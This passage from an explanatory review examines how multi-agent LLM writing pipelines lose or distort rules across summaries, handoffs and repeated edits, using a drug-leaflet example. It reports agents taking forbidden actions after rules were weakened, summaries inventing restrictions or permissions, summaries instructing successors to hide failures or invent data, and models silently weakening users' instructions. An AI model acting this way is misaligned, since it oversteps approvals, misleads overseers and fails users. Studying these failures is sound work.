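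Tirmazi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of compaction. Selection keeps some items and drops the rest, while generation can write new text. They prove that generation can take less space. To record which of 1,024 known items are present, generation needs 1,024 bits, one per item. Selection has to keep every item that is present, at ten bits each, so it needs up to 10,240 bits. Deployed agents mostly rely on generation. For a writing brief, though, selection has a practical advantage that the theorem doesn't cover, because a rule kept word for word cannot turn into a milder one.

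The theory covers a single compaction. Compacting the same material again can only lose more, but how errors grow over many compactions is still an open problem. The theory also establishes what is possible, and a language model may fall short of that. In a case study, the researchers gave Anthropic's compaction service a list of 15,000 items and told it that the summary would be used only to check whether an item was on the list. The answers were close to random guessing. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for such questions, made far fewer errors in the same space.

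Summarizing the full history each time would avoid the compounding, as Liu's experiment with notes suggested, but it is slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that one 100,000-token summary of an 800,000-token session with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes. Agents therefore usually carry the old summary forward, even when the complete transcript is stored.

### A separate list of rules

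If the rules are short and the summariser is unreliable, the system can pass the rules on without summarising them. Wang and colleagues first tried the simpler fix of adding an instruction to preserve every lasting constraint. On chat histories, this raised retention from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, but most constraints were still left out.

Their extractor worked much better. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each user message as it arrives and looks for instructions that would still apply if the user asked about something unrelated several messages later. It adds a one-sentence version of each to a list. After every compaction, the program attaches the list to the end of the summary, in effect re-grounding the agent in the rules alone. The list retained 90.3% to 95.1% of the constraints, depending on the kind of history. On multiple-choice tests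 of behaviour, where guessing would score 50%, compliance rose from about 54% to between 93.4% and 96.3%.

The extractor would need some adapting for the hospital. Its test for lasting instructions would probably reject "Stay within 600 words", because that limit wouldn't apply to an unrelated request. A program can copy the original brief, so the extractor would be more useful for rules that the clinician adds along the way. The extractor was weakest on constraints about what the agent may do, which include approvals, and missed nearly 12% of them. Wang and colleagues' procedure also only adds to the list, so a rule that the clinician later lifts would stay on it. Other designs go further and store each constraint as a signed record.

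### Rules that remain but stop binding

When agents restate a rule in their own words instead of copying it, they can keep its subject but lose the obligation. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes semantic availability, which means the information survives, from operational preservation, which means it still restricts what the next agent may do. For example, "Clinician approval still outstanding" preserves the information that approval is missing but doesn't restrict the next agent's actions.

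The distinction makes retention harder to measure. A checker that searches the summary for the word "approval" would pass this sentence. Wang and colleagues' judge applied a stricter test, counting a rule as lost if a later agent could no longer recover it as a requirement, so the losses they reported may include rules that were only weakened.

Sun and colleagues describe a binding condition by four fields, which for the leaflet would look like this.

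| Field | Content for the leaflet |
|---|---|
| Stop status | Do not release the leaflet |
| Unresolved prerequisite | It has no clinician's approval |
| Responsible authority | The clinician |
| Permitted fallback | Send her the draft and wait |

Their experiment had 1,296 episodes about invented office tasks, such as sharing a restricted document. In each, a reviewing agent with the full information correctly identified a missing approval or similar obstacle. A generator then wrote a handoff, and an executor that could not see the underlying policy chose an action. The researchers varied how the generator wrote the handoff but kept the permissions the same. They counted a condition as deactivated when the handoff omitted it, lacked essential fields, or presented it as less than a requirement.

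| How the handoff treated the condition | Conditions deactivated | Forbidden action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Passed it on directly | 0% | 0% |
| Shortened it but kept its structure | 27.8% | 0% |
| Fitted it into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Left the open question to the next agent | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Shortened it repeatedly | 97.2% | 31.9% |

The wording generally shifted from a requirement towards a caveat, an optional check or a matter for later. Repeated shortening damaged the handoffs most, but leaving the decision to the next agent led to about twice as many forbidden actions as repeated shortening did. An executor seems more likely to go ahead when the handoff presents the decision as the executor's own.

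The 97.2% includes omission as well as weakening. The prerequisite was lost or weakened in 73.6% of those repeatedly shortened handoffs. In at least another 23%, the prerequisite was intact but the condition had still stopped binding.

These rates don't estimate how often ordinary handoffs fail, because the researchers designed the conditions to put pressure on the rule. The repeated shortening happened within a single model response that simulated several stages. The executor also had instructions not to treat caveats as obstacles, which makes a forbidden action a fairly natural result of a weakened handoff. The models also differed a lot, with deactivation rates across all conditions of 16.2% for Qwen3.5-397B and 70.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro without extended reasoning. GPT-5.4-mini never chose a forbidden action, although 22.7% of its conditions were deactivated.

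### Repairing the handoff or only the action

The researchers next ran each of 64 handoffs, most of them damaged, through two executor set-ups. The executors recognised the obstacle in 6.2% of runs and chose a forbidden action in 85.2%. After a program restored all four fields, recognition rose to 99.2% and forbidden actions fell to zero. The repair also replaced the handoff's recommended action with the permitted fallback, which probably accounts for part of the improvement.

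A related test restored one field at a time in newly written handoffs. Without any repair, executors chose a forbidden action in 81.2% of runs. Adding only the missing prerequisite reduced this to 73.4%, naming only the responsible authority to 21.9%, and giving only the fallback to 10.9%. An explicit stop label reduced it to zero. For the leaflet, "Do not release" would be much better to pass on than "Approval outstanding" and would not make the handoff longer.

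Sun and colleagues also left the 64 handoffs unchanged and told the executor to check whether it had authorisation. Forbidden actions dropped from 85.2% to 1.6%, although 95.3% of the handoffs were still deactivated. Someone who checked only the final actions would have concluded that the pipeline was working.

That may be good enough if the executor is the last agent and always makes the check. The weakened rule becomes a problem when another agent uses the same handoff. Suppose the hospital's release program blocks publication without a clinician's approval, so the English leaflet waits as it should. A translation agent that works from the editor's summary and publishes through a different system would receive the weakened rule without that safeguard. To find the weakened rule, the hospital would have to inspect the summaries as well as the releases.

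Most of this evidence concerns actions such as sending, deleting and sharing, where a forbidden step is easy to identify. Violations are often harder to identify in prose. If a summary changes "make no claim beyond the label" to "keep claims close to the label", a writer may produce a sentence that two pharmacists disagree about, one saying it goes beyond the label and the other saying it doesn't. Summaries probably drop or weaken writing rules in the same way as rules about actions, but these rates can't be used to estimate how often that would lead to a faulty leaflet.

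### Rules that nobody made

A summary can also contain too many rules, or permissions that do not exist. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, tested this with invented office and coding tasks. Each task had a ledger of which actions were allowed, which were forbidden, and which needed approval, and from whom. An agent worked for a while and then wrote a summary for itself. A successor continued from that summary without seeing the original request.

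A rule-based program flagged suspicious sentences, and two separate runs of Claude Opus 5.5 compared them with the ledger. Unsupported restrictions appeared in 1.2% of the summaries by Qwen3-8B and 2.4% of those by gpt-oss-20b. Unsupported permissions were rarer, at 0.1% and 1.3%. The true rates could be higher, since nobody read the summaries that the program had not flagged. The model judges are also a weak point, because their agreement with Chu's own labels on 60 items was only 0.38, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

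The problem extends beyond small open-weight models. Chu describes OpenAI reports on summaries from its own training runs. In one, a successor followed restrictions its predecessor had made up. In another, OpenAI flagged instructions to hide failures or invent missing data in 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of another's.

False permissions in summaries were often based on something that had happened. In one run, a colleague approved renaming a folder, then withdrew the approval two steps later. The summary mentioned the approval, with a condition attached, but left out the withdrawal. Chu restored the environment to the moment of compaction and ran the successor agent four times. It renamed the folder in two of those runs, but in none of the runs where neutral filler replaced the false sentence.

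In two sets of such replays, removing false permissions cut the number of runs with unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 out of 120. Chu combined the two sets after seeing the results. A later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 out of 48, which could be due to chance. Successors with the full history took no unauthorised actions in the first two sets and four in the later one.

The leaflet could fail in the same way if the clinician approved a draft, then withdrew her approval after noticing an error in the dose. A summary that mentioned the approval but not the withdrawal would be worse than one that omitted the approval rule, because an agent that checked for approval would find it.

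Invented restrictions are less dangerous and harder to undo. They can make an agent ask for approval it does not need, but removing them hardly changed how often successors asked in the main planned test, from 126 of 148 runs to 119. A follow-up found a somewhat larger drop that depended heavily on a few tasks. Many of these restrictions arose when the system refused an agent's request to act on the wrong target and the summary recorded the refusal as a general need for approval. Deleting that sentence still left the successor without the right target, but stating the true permission reduced the runs with requests to 43 of 148.

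Other restrictions came from a vague sentence in the agents' standing instructions, "Some actions need approval." In 46 of 64 cases from the development tasks, the agent had speculated before the summary that the action might need approval. Chu replaced the sentence with one saying that an action needed approval only if the rules or the user's request required it. The share of summaries with an unsupported restriction fell from 5.0% to 1.8% on the development tasks, and from 1.8% to 0.3% on a separate set of tasks. On the separate set, agents asked about actions that did need approval almost as often as before, in 2,199 of 3,840 runs compared with 2,205.

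The new sentence is safe only if the rules or the request name every approval the work requires. The leaflet's brief names one, for release. If the hospital also expects its legal department to see any new warning, but nobody has written this down, agents following the new sentence would not ask the legal department.

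## How do parts written or rewritten separately stay consistent?

A leaflet can follow every rule in its brief and still contradict itself, because no brief settles every word and fact in advance. Agents writing sections in parallel may use different terms or state conflicting facts. An editor that repeatedly rewrites the combined text can damage passages that were already correct.

### How three writers come to use two names

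Suppose the approved label uses the brand name Zelmorin in its running text and the chemical name, zelmoride, in its tables. The researcher copies passages from both into the notes. Two section writers work mainly from the running text and write "Zelmorin", while the side-effects writer works from a table and writes "zelmoride". Constraint 6 forbids the chemical name, but the planner left that rule out of the outline. Each section uses one name throughout, so reading the sections one at a time won't reveal the inconsistency, but a patient who reads the whole leaflet may think there are two drugs.

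Other disagreements break no rule in the brief. The dosing writer tells patients who forget a tablet to take it as soon as they remember, while the side-effects writer tells them to skip it. One section addresses the reader as "you" and another refers to "patients". Two writers covered missed tablets, but nobody covered taking too many, because the outline did not assign that topic.

### How often do long texts contradict themselves?

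A single model can also contradict itself in a long text. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, gave models 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Their benchmark, ConStory-Bench, has 19 types of error in five groups. Most of the stories came from one model working alone, so parallel writing cannot explain the errors in those stories.

| Group | Types of error |
|---|---|
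| Timeline and plot | Conflicting dates, durations or simultaneous events; effects without causes; faulty causal logic; abandoned plot elements |
| Characters | Contradictory memories or knowledge; fluctuating skills; forgotten abilities |
| World and setting | Violations of the story's own rules, of social norms or of geography |
| Facts and details | Mismatched appearances, names or quantities |
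| Narrative and style | Confused perspective; inconsistent tone; shifts of style |

The two names for Zelmorin would count as a name mismatch. A checking program built on o4-mini picked out passages that might conflict, compared them in pairs and quoted both sides of each contradiction. GPT-5 had the lowest error rate, at 0.11 per 10,000 words, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.31 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.52. LongAlign-13B, a small open model, had the highest, at 3.66. DOME, a multi-step system that stores facts from earlier chapters, had a rate of 1.03. Errors of fact and timeline were the most common.

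The true rates are almost certainly higher, because the program found only 550 of the 1,000 errors the researchers planted in stories. Two professional novelists found 171, so a final read by a human may well miss errors too. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, also point out that the benchmark's released code counts each type of error at most once per story.

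Wan and Chen used a different judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and found far more errors. Stories of about 10,000 words that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote in one call had 5.4 errors per 10,000 words, even when the researchers counted each type only once. Luna is newer than GPT-5 and unlikely to be nearly 50 times less consistent, so most of the difference probably comes from the judge. Such rates are useful for comparing systems within one study, but the hospital can't use them to estimate how many contradictions to expect.

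In ConStory-Bench, conflicting names appeared on average 23% of the story's length apart, or roughly 2,000 words in a story of 9,000. The conflicting passages in a slip of perspective were only about 5% apart. An agent that reads one chapter could therefore notice many slips in perspective but would often see only one of two conflicting names. Errors of style hardly correlated with the other groups of errors, so a text that passes a fact check may still have an uneven voice.

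Longer texts give a model more chances to contradict itself, but the number of contradictions per word does not always rise. *ConWriter* (2026), which presents a story-writing system with its own memory and repair steps, reports that some models made fewer errors per word in the longer test stories than in the shorter ones.

### Outlines and glossaries

The simplest way to keep sections consistent is a shared outline that assigns every topic to one section. *DeepWriter* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that depends heavily on its outline to write non-fiction books of more than 100,000 words. One agent drafts the outline and then simulates a panel of experts, who look up sources and argue about what is missing. In an example about the technology behind Bitcoin, a simulated ethicist asks for social consequences to run through the whole book. In its summary, the moderator tells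 the planner to put them in every chapter, a decision that an agent drafting one chapter could not have made.

A writing agent then searches for sources in Chinese and English. If it finds nothing suitable for a heading, it splits the heading into narrower ones and searches again. It drafts each part from the sources, the outline and the text so far, and matches passages to their sources. Two more agents add trivia and images.

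Wang and colleagues ran DeepWriter on Qwen3-32B and compared its output with 18 published books. On their 100-point scale, it scored 80.92, while Co-STORM, a relative of STORM in which agents hold a conversation, scored 47.23. But 22.57 of DeepWriter's points were for trivia and images, which Co-STORM does not produce. On outline and text alone, DeepWriter scored 58.35.

The scale includes ratings of coherence and organisation but no count of contradictions between chapters, and Wang and colleagues leave memory across sections to future work. The results are therefore decent evidence that careful outlining improves coverage, but weak evidence that the chapters agree with each other. The paper also gives two figures for DeepWriter's citation precision, 68.24 in the text and 78.24 in a table. The lower figure would put DeepWriter slightly behind Co-STORM, which scored 68.83.

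An outline rarely specifies wording, so the hospital could give all three section writers a glossary with the entry "Zelmorin; never zelmoride". An ordinary program can insert the glossary into every writer's input and search the finished text for the forbidden name. But the glossary can only contain decisions that someone made before drafting began, and nobody would have thought to include "tablet" and "pill" until both had appeared.

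### Writing in series with a running record

Writing the parts in order helps with such choices, but the text so far may grow too long to pass along, so later writers need a shorter account of it. Wan and Chen's story-writing system, NSTAgent, keeps a structured record for this purpose. A planner first writes an outline, which then stays fixed. For each chapter, the model receives the original request, the outline and a record with three parts:

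- Character entries describe where each character is and what they want, know and own. The model replaces an entry as a whole when something changes.
- Past events are those that the outline does not mention but that could matter later.
- Open promises include planted clues and unanswered questions. The model removes a promise once a chapter has fulfilled it.

The model does not receive the earlier chapters, but it can search or read them and correct a specific passage if it finds a contradiction. The comparison system wrote from the same outline and received a story summary, which the model rewrote after each chapter. The table gives contradictions per 10,000 words.

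| Target length in words | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, summary | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, record | GPT-5.6 Luna, summary | GPT-5.6 Luna, record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.17 | 6.39 | 6.65 | 6.83 |
| 20,000 | 10.92 | 8.35 | 8.97 | 7.70 |
| 50,000 | 11.46 | 8.91 | 9.10 | 7.70 |
| 100,000 | 11.82 | 7.24 | 9.37 | 7.22 |

At 10,000 words, the difference for Luna was small enough to be due to chance, presumably because a strong model can fit most of what matters into a summary. At 100,000 words, the record was clearly better for both models, and with DeepSeek it cost about as much as the summary ($1.32 per story, compared with $1.39). The judge came from the same developer as one of the writing models, but the record also did better in longer stories by the other model. A 600-word leaflet is too short to need this kind of record, but a hospital's full treatment manual might benefit from one.

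The model made fewer errors when it had both the record and access to the text itself. In 20,000-word stories by DeepSeek, removing the record raised the error rate from 8.35 to 9.40. Keeping the record but removing the tools to read, search and correct earlier chapters raised it to 9.79. Without the record, the model looked things up 53 times per story instead of 31 and still made more errors.

A running record helps only agents that start after it has entries. If the hospital's three section writers start together, each receives an empty record, and the names can diverge as before. The hospital would have to settle the names in a glossary first or have the writers work one after another, which is slower. The tender-writing system drafts in series only for the questions within each section.

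### Revising the whole before the parts

An editor that reads the joined text can remove contradictions that no section writer could see, but each local change may introduce a new one. *Plug-and-Play Dramaturge* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that revises narrative scripts in several rounds. To address this problem, it gives decisions about the whole text priority over decisions about its parts.

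In each round, four agents read the whole script and assess its appeal, characters, themes and structure. Another agent merges their suggestions into one plan. Four inspectors then examine each scene, and the system discards any of their suggestions that conflict with the plan. Editors revise the storyline, scenes and dialogue, and a final agent compares every scene with the storyline. When a round improves the script by less than one point out of 100, the system freezes the storyline and works only on details.

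The plan for the leaflet might be to cover missed tablets only in the dosing section. The system would then reject a suggestion to expand the advice about them in the side-effects section, even if the suggestion seemed sensible there.

Xie and colleagues tested Dramaturge on 100 scripts, with GPT-4.1-mini revising and Gemini 2.5 Pro judging. The average score rose from 55.2 to 84.6 out of 100. When a single model revised the scripts with all the agents' instructions in one prompt, GPT-4.1-mini reached 68.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 78.2. Forty-two professional scriptwriters also compared the results without knowing which system had produced them. They preferred Dramaturge's scripts to Gemini's in 58% to 66% of comparisons, depending on the aspect, and Gemini's in 8% to 11%.

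Both levels of review raised the score. It was 68.3 with the editors alone, 72.2 with only the scene inspectors added, 74.7 with only the whole-script review added, and 84.6 with the full system.

The evidence about consistency is less direct, because nobody counted contradictions. When GPT-4o or Qwen-max revised alone, the scores for individual scenes fell slightly. The single revisers also ended with lower scores when the researchers made them continue for as many rounds as Dramaturge. Xie and colleagues attribute both results to new inconsistencies. That is plausible, but the judge marked dialogue and character, so duller writing could also have lowered the scores.

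A final pass can also make a text consistent by removing something true. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, Su (2026) tested eight models as senior agents, which turn other agents' reports into a final answer. In up to 65% of the claims they cited, the senior agents left out limitations that those agents had stated. Explicit instructions about their duties reduced such failures but did not eliminate them. In the leaflet, an editor matching one section's tone to another's could easily cut the "can" from "can reduce the number of migraine days".

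A final reader can also miss contradictions in a very long document. When Wan and Chen's judge read whole stories, the rate of contradictions it reported fell by roughly 40% between 20,000 and 50,000 words, and again between 50,000 and 100,000. They attribute this to the judge's inability to list every contradiction in such a long text, so they asked it to report only those that surfaced in roughly the last 10,000 words, using everything before as evidence. An editor could check a whole manual this way, one stretch at a time.

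The table shows how the devices would probably deal with the faults in the Zelmorin leaflet.

| Device | Two names for the drug | Conflicting advice on missed tablets | No advice on taking too many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared outline | Prevents it only if the planner includes the naming rule | Prevents it if one section owns the topic | Prevents it if the planner lists the topic |
| Glossary | Prevents it, and a program can check | No effect | No effect |
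| Running record, with sections in series | Later writers can see which name is in use | Later writers can see the advice if the record includes it | Helps only if someone records the topic as still open |
| Final pass over the whole text | Likely to reveal it | May reveal it, but the editor needs the label to choose the right advice | Easy to miss without a list of topics |

### What repeated editing does to a document

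Further editing can damage sections that already agree. This damage is hard to measure because a useful edit also changes the document, and there is usually no correct version to compare the result with. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, solved this by using edits that a later instruction can reverse. In one example, a model splits a charity's accounts into a separate file for each category of expense, and a fresh session then merges the files back into one, in date order. A perfect model would restore the original.

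If s is the original document and ŝ is the version after k edits, or k/2 round trips, the score is

RS@k = sim(s, ŝ)

Here sim is a similarity score between 0 and 1, which the paper reports as a percentage. The researchers wrote a different measure for each field so that the score would depend on meaning instead of wording. For recipes, a program extracts the ingredients, steps and tips and weights them 40%, 40% and 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg does not affect the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers the score sharply.

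The benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 fields, from accounting to music notation, and uses real documents, most of them 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long. Each of 19 models made ten round trips per document, or 20 edits. These are the scores for six of them.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
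| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The best three models lost 25% on average, and the average loss across all 19 was 50%. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two edits but far apart after 20, so a short test would have been misleading. Python code was the only field in which most models (17 of the 19) kept a score of at least 98%. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that level in 11 of the 52 fields.

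Individual documents mostly suffered a few large losses, although the averages suggest steady erosion. Round trips that lowered the score by ten points or more accounted for over 80% of the total damage. By the end, 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and 55% of GPT-5.4's had at least one such loss. Weaker models mainly deleted content, which a reader can often notice. With the strongest models, more of the damage came from altered content, such as a figure that is still there but wrong.

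GPT-5.4 also did worse on longer documents. After 20 edits, it scored 91.4 on documents of 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of 10,000. The leaflet, at 600 words, would be near the safer end. GPT-5.4's score on the main test rose from 71.5 to 77.8 when the researchers removed unrelated documents from its input, so the hospital should probably keep old leaflets for other drugs out of the editor's context.

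### The limits of round trips

A round trip measures only whether content survives an edit and its reversal. It cannot show which of the two caused a loss, or whether the first edit was good. A model that does only part of the first edit has less to reverse, so it may score better. Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 review over 12,000 individual edits and found that the models had only partially completed about one in six. The scores may therefore be slightly too high.

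In other respects the test is harsher than ordinary editing. Many tasks involve splitting, sorting or merging a whole document, and models did worse on these than on local changes. Each edit also happens in a new session, with no user to point out mistakes. The test excludes much of what a prose editor does, because instructions such as "make this warmer" or "cut this to 600 words" cannot be reversed in a unique way. The 25% is therefore a poor estimate of how much of a leaflet would be wrong after 20 rounds of copy-editing, but it is good evidence that the models of early 2026 could not be relied on to preserve the parts of a document they were not asked to change.

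Newer models probably do better. The test score rose from 14.7 for GPT-4o to 71.5 for GPT-5.4, with 16 months between the two versions tested. But more capable models can also change a text on purpose. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 models 145 lawful and clear business requests, such as writing up payment terms that the parties had already negotiated, and counted how often each model weakened or altered the instructions without saying so. Claude Opus 5.5 did this in 42.8% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%, while the other 13 models averaged 5.8%.

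These were first drafts, so they are not evidence about damage from repeated editing. They do suggest that an editor of the leaflet might soften "call an ambulance if you faint" as too alarming and return the text without mentioning the change.

### Patches instead of rewrites

When a model regenerates a whole document to change one sentence, it must also reproduce every other sentence. Suppose the leaflet has 40 sentences, and the editor reproduces each one correctly with probability 0.999, independently of the others. The probability that all 40 remain correct is 0.999⁴⁰ ≈ 0.96 after one rewrite and 0.999⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 0.45 after 20. If each edit replaces only two sentences, an ordinary program can keep the other 38 unchanged. Real errors cluster, as DELEGATE-52 showed, so these numbers only illustrate how much more text a full rewrite puts at risk.

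*PaperDebugger* (Hou, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an academic writing assistant that proposes changes as patches inside Overleaf, an online editor for scientific papers. The writer selects a passage and asks for a critique or revision. Agents criticise and rewrite the passage, then produce a patch that shows the old and new wording for comparison. The text changes only if the writer accepts the patch. The change from "can reduce" to "reduces" is easier to see in such a comparison than in a regenerated leaflet of 600 words.

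Between May 2025 and January 2026, users viewed 4,593 of these comparisons and inserted 2,697 patches, but Hou and colleagues did not measure whether the feature prevented damage.

The nearest evidence comes from DELEGATE-52. Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models tools for reading files, writing files and running code, which should have allowed targeted edits. All four scored lower than they did without tools, by six points on average. GPT-5.4 fell from 71.5 to 68.3 and GPT-4.1 from 49.5 to 40.4. However, the models often wrote files out themselves instead of making targeted edits. GPT-4.1 did this for 75% of its edits and GPT-5.4 for 49%. The tools were also basic, and using them at least doubled the amount of text the models had to read. The result shows that access to tools is not enough, but it leaves open how well a system would do if it accepted only small patches.

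Patches also preserve text that a change has made wrong. Suppose the regulator revises the label so that patients take 5 mg for fourteen days instead of seven. A patch corrects the dosing section, but the side-effects section still warns that nausea may return "in your second week, when the dose goes up". An editor rewriting the whole leaflet might have corrected that warning. A program that lists every other sentence containing "5 mg" or "seven days" would miss it, so someone still has to read the whole leaflet after a substantive change.

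## Can reviewing agents catch the errors that earlier stages made?

The Zelmorin pipeline's checker reads the whole leaflet just before the clinician does. The verification failures that Cemri and colleagues counted suggest that a checker alone guarantees little. Its value depends largely on what it can compare the text with and what the pipeline does after it flags a passage.

### Programs, models and people

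A program compares strings and numbers, a model reads the text against a list of criteria, and a human can settle cases that the criteria leave open. Many of the leaflet's constraints need more than one of these checks.

| Constraint | What a program can decide | What remains for a model or a human |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Exact dose | Whether both doses and "seven days" appear | A model can tell whether the sentence puts them in the right order |
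| 2. Three urgent signs | Whether the words appear | A model can tell whether the text sends the patient for urgent care |
| 3. Helpline number | All of it | Nothing |
| 4. 600 words | All of it | Nothing |
| 5. Standard headings | All of it | Nothing |
| 6. "Zelmorin" every time | Whether a listed alternative appears | A model can spot an abbreviation that nobody listed |
| 7. Sixth-grade reading level | A readability score | Patients can show whether they understand the text |
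| 8. No claim beyond the label | Nothing | A model with the label can find suspect claims, and a pharmacist decides the close ones |
| 9. No other migraine medicines | Whether a listed name appears | A model can spot "older tablets" |
| 10. No advice to change the dose | Nothing | A model can find such advice, and a clinician decides whether swelling of the face is an exception |
| 11. Figures checked before the clinician reads | Whether the check ran first | Nothing |
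| 12. Clinician's approval | Whether the record shows approval of this version | Only the clinician can approve |

A model given all twelve of the leaflet's constraints in one prompt may misjudge at least one, although writing that prompt is less work than writing a set of small programs. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 12 models on criteria that a program can verify, such as a ban on commas. The models judged correctly 81% to 91% of the time, with GPT-5 among the best. If a model judged each constraint correctly with probability 0.9, independently of the others, it would get all twelve right for 0.9¹² ≈ 28% of leaflets. The newest models probably do better, but counting words with a program takes very little computation.

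Human checks are slow and miss errors. The two novelists who looked for contradictions planted in stories missed most of them. The clinician's time is therefore best spent on constraints 8 and 10, which depend on medical judgement.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose the hospital has 100 leaflet sections to review, and 20 of them contain a fault. A reviewer catches 80% of faulty sections and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. It flags 16 faulty sections, misses 4 and flags 8 sound ones, so a third of its 24 flags are false alarms.

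If the clinician reads only the flagged sections, she will miss the four remaining faults, which are in the 76 sections that passed. If she also reads ten of the passed sections at random, she has about a 44% chance of finding at least one of the four.

The hospital could add another reviewer with the same error rates. The result depends on whether the two reviewers make mistakes independently and whether one flag is enough to hold a section back.

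| Arrangement | Faults missed | Sound sections flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 4 | 8 |
| Two independent reviewers, one flag is enough | 0.8 | 15.2 |
| Two independent reviewers, both must flag | 7.2 | 0.8 |
| Two reviewers that make identical mistakes | 4 | 8 |

Real reviewers usually fall between independent and identical. If each misses a fault with probability m, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

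P(both miss) = m² + ρ × m(1 − m)

With m = 0.2, this gives 0.04 for independent reviewers (ρ = 0) and 0.20 for identical ones (ρ = 1).

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) planted 346 wrong figures in financial texts and asked several models to find them. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 95 and DeepSeek-V3.2 missed 84. If their misses were independent, about 23 figures would have been missed by both models. Both missed 45, which gives an estimate of roughly 0.33 for the correlation ρ. At that level, the hospital's two reviewers would leave about two faults in the 100 sections. The second reviewer would still be useful, but less so than its accuracy alone suggests.

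### How a wrong figure becomes harder to catch

Singh and Pawar's experiment was mainly designed to follow those figures through a pipeline of four agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini. A researcher extracted figures from company filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned these into a report, and a reviewer checked the report for internal consistency. Each agent saw only the previous agent's text. A program altered the figures immediately after the researcher's stage, changing dollar amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

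In the paper's example, Boeing's costs are misstated as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst uses the wrong figure to calculate an 8.3% rise, and the writer attributes the rise to supply-chain problems. The reviewer has no filing to check the figure against and approves the argument, which is coherent.

Singh and Pawar then looked for the planted errors in each agent's output, using both GPT-4o, which had no sources, and a program that had the correct figures.

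| Output examined | GPT-4o | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% |

In the final output, both methods missed the same 23.7% of the errors. Some of these incorrect figures may have dropped out of the text. In a later run of the pipeline with Gemini 2.5 Flash and no checks, only 60.7% of the planted errors remained at the end, so the decline probably reflects both errors that became harder to recognise and errors that disappeared. The paper does not report how often the reviewing model flagged correct figures, so GPT-4o's 72.0% result is weak evidence of how useful it would be as a reviewer.

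A stronger model catches more errors but still misses some. Qwen3.5-397B found 87.0% of the errors in the researcher's output, including 98.0% of the wrong percentages but only 85.6% of the wrong dollar amounts. Without the filing, a model can only notice numbers that look implausible, and a wrong dose of 50 mg would look plausible for an unfamiliar tablet.

### Why longer chains sometimes help

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) appear to find the opposite. They ran 500 chains of two or three agents on general topics such as DNA and the Roman Empire, using GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3-70B. They scored each answer's unsupported claims from 0 to 1 by combining a comparison against reference facts with a model's judgement. In the three-agent chains, the average score improved from 0.422 to 0.272, but factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

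What happened to individual claims helps explain both changes. Agents corrected 35.2% of the tracked claims and weakened another 19.4%. They preserved errors in 21.3% of cases and made them worse in 7.3%. They also deleted 11.4% of the claims and overcorrected 3.8%, damaging or removing statements that had been right. Deleting claims can reduce the number of unsupported ones, but it may also remove true ones.

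Revision seems to have helped, but the choice of final model accounts for some of the gain. The average score for all of Llama's answers matches the third agents' average to six decimal places, so Llama apparently always came third in the main test. When the researchers varied the order, chains ending with Llama scored 0.263 and 0.271, and chains ending with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338 (lower is better). The chains ending with GPT-5.3 still did better than that model's average of 0.418 in the main test, where it apparently always went first.

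The two experiments' results are compatible because the agents had different information and different jobs. Jamshidi and colleagues' agents received the original prompt and every earlier answer, and they revised text on subjects all the models had learned about in training. Singh and Pawar's agents had only the previous text, and a model can't reliably recall a company's costs. They also transformed the figures instead of revising the same answer, which hid the evidence of the error.

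The studies also used different measures. Jamshidi and colleagues scored whole answers, which can improve on average while a serious error remains, whereas Singh and Pawar tracked specific errors. In the Zelmorin pipeline, later agents might well correct a false general statement about migraines, but they could not detect a wrong dose without the label.

### From a flag to a repair

It therefore makes sense to check the text before the next agent transforms it. Singh and Pawar tested this by putting a program at each of the three handoffs. The program compared figures with reference data and passed corrections to the next agent.

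| | No check | Check at the end | Check at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors surviving | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score out of 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The paper concludes that timing matters more than method, but the comparison is biased against the final check. It could detect errors but not correct them, so it had almost no chance of lowering the survival rate. A pipeline that sent the report back after a final check might have done much better.

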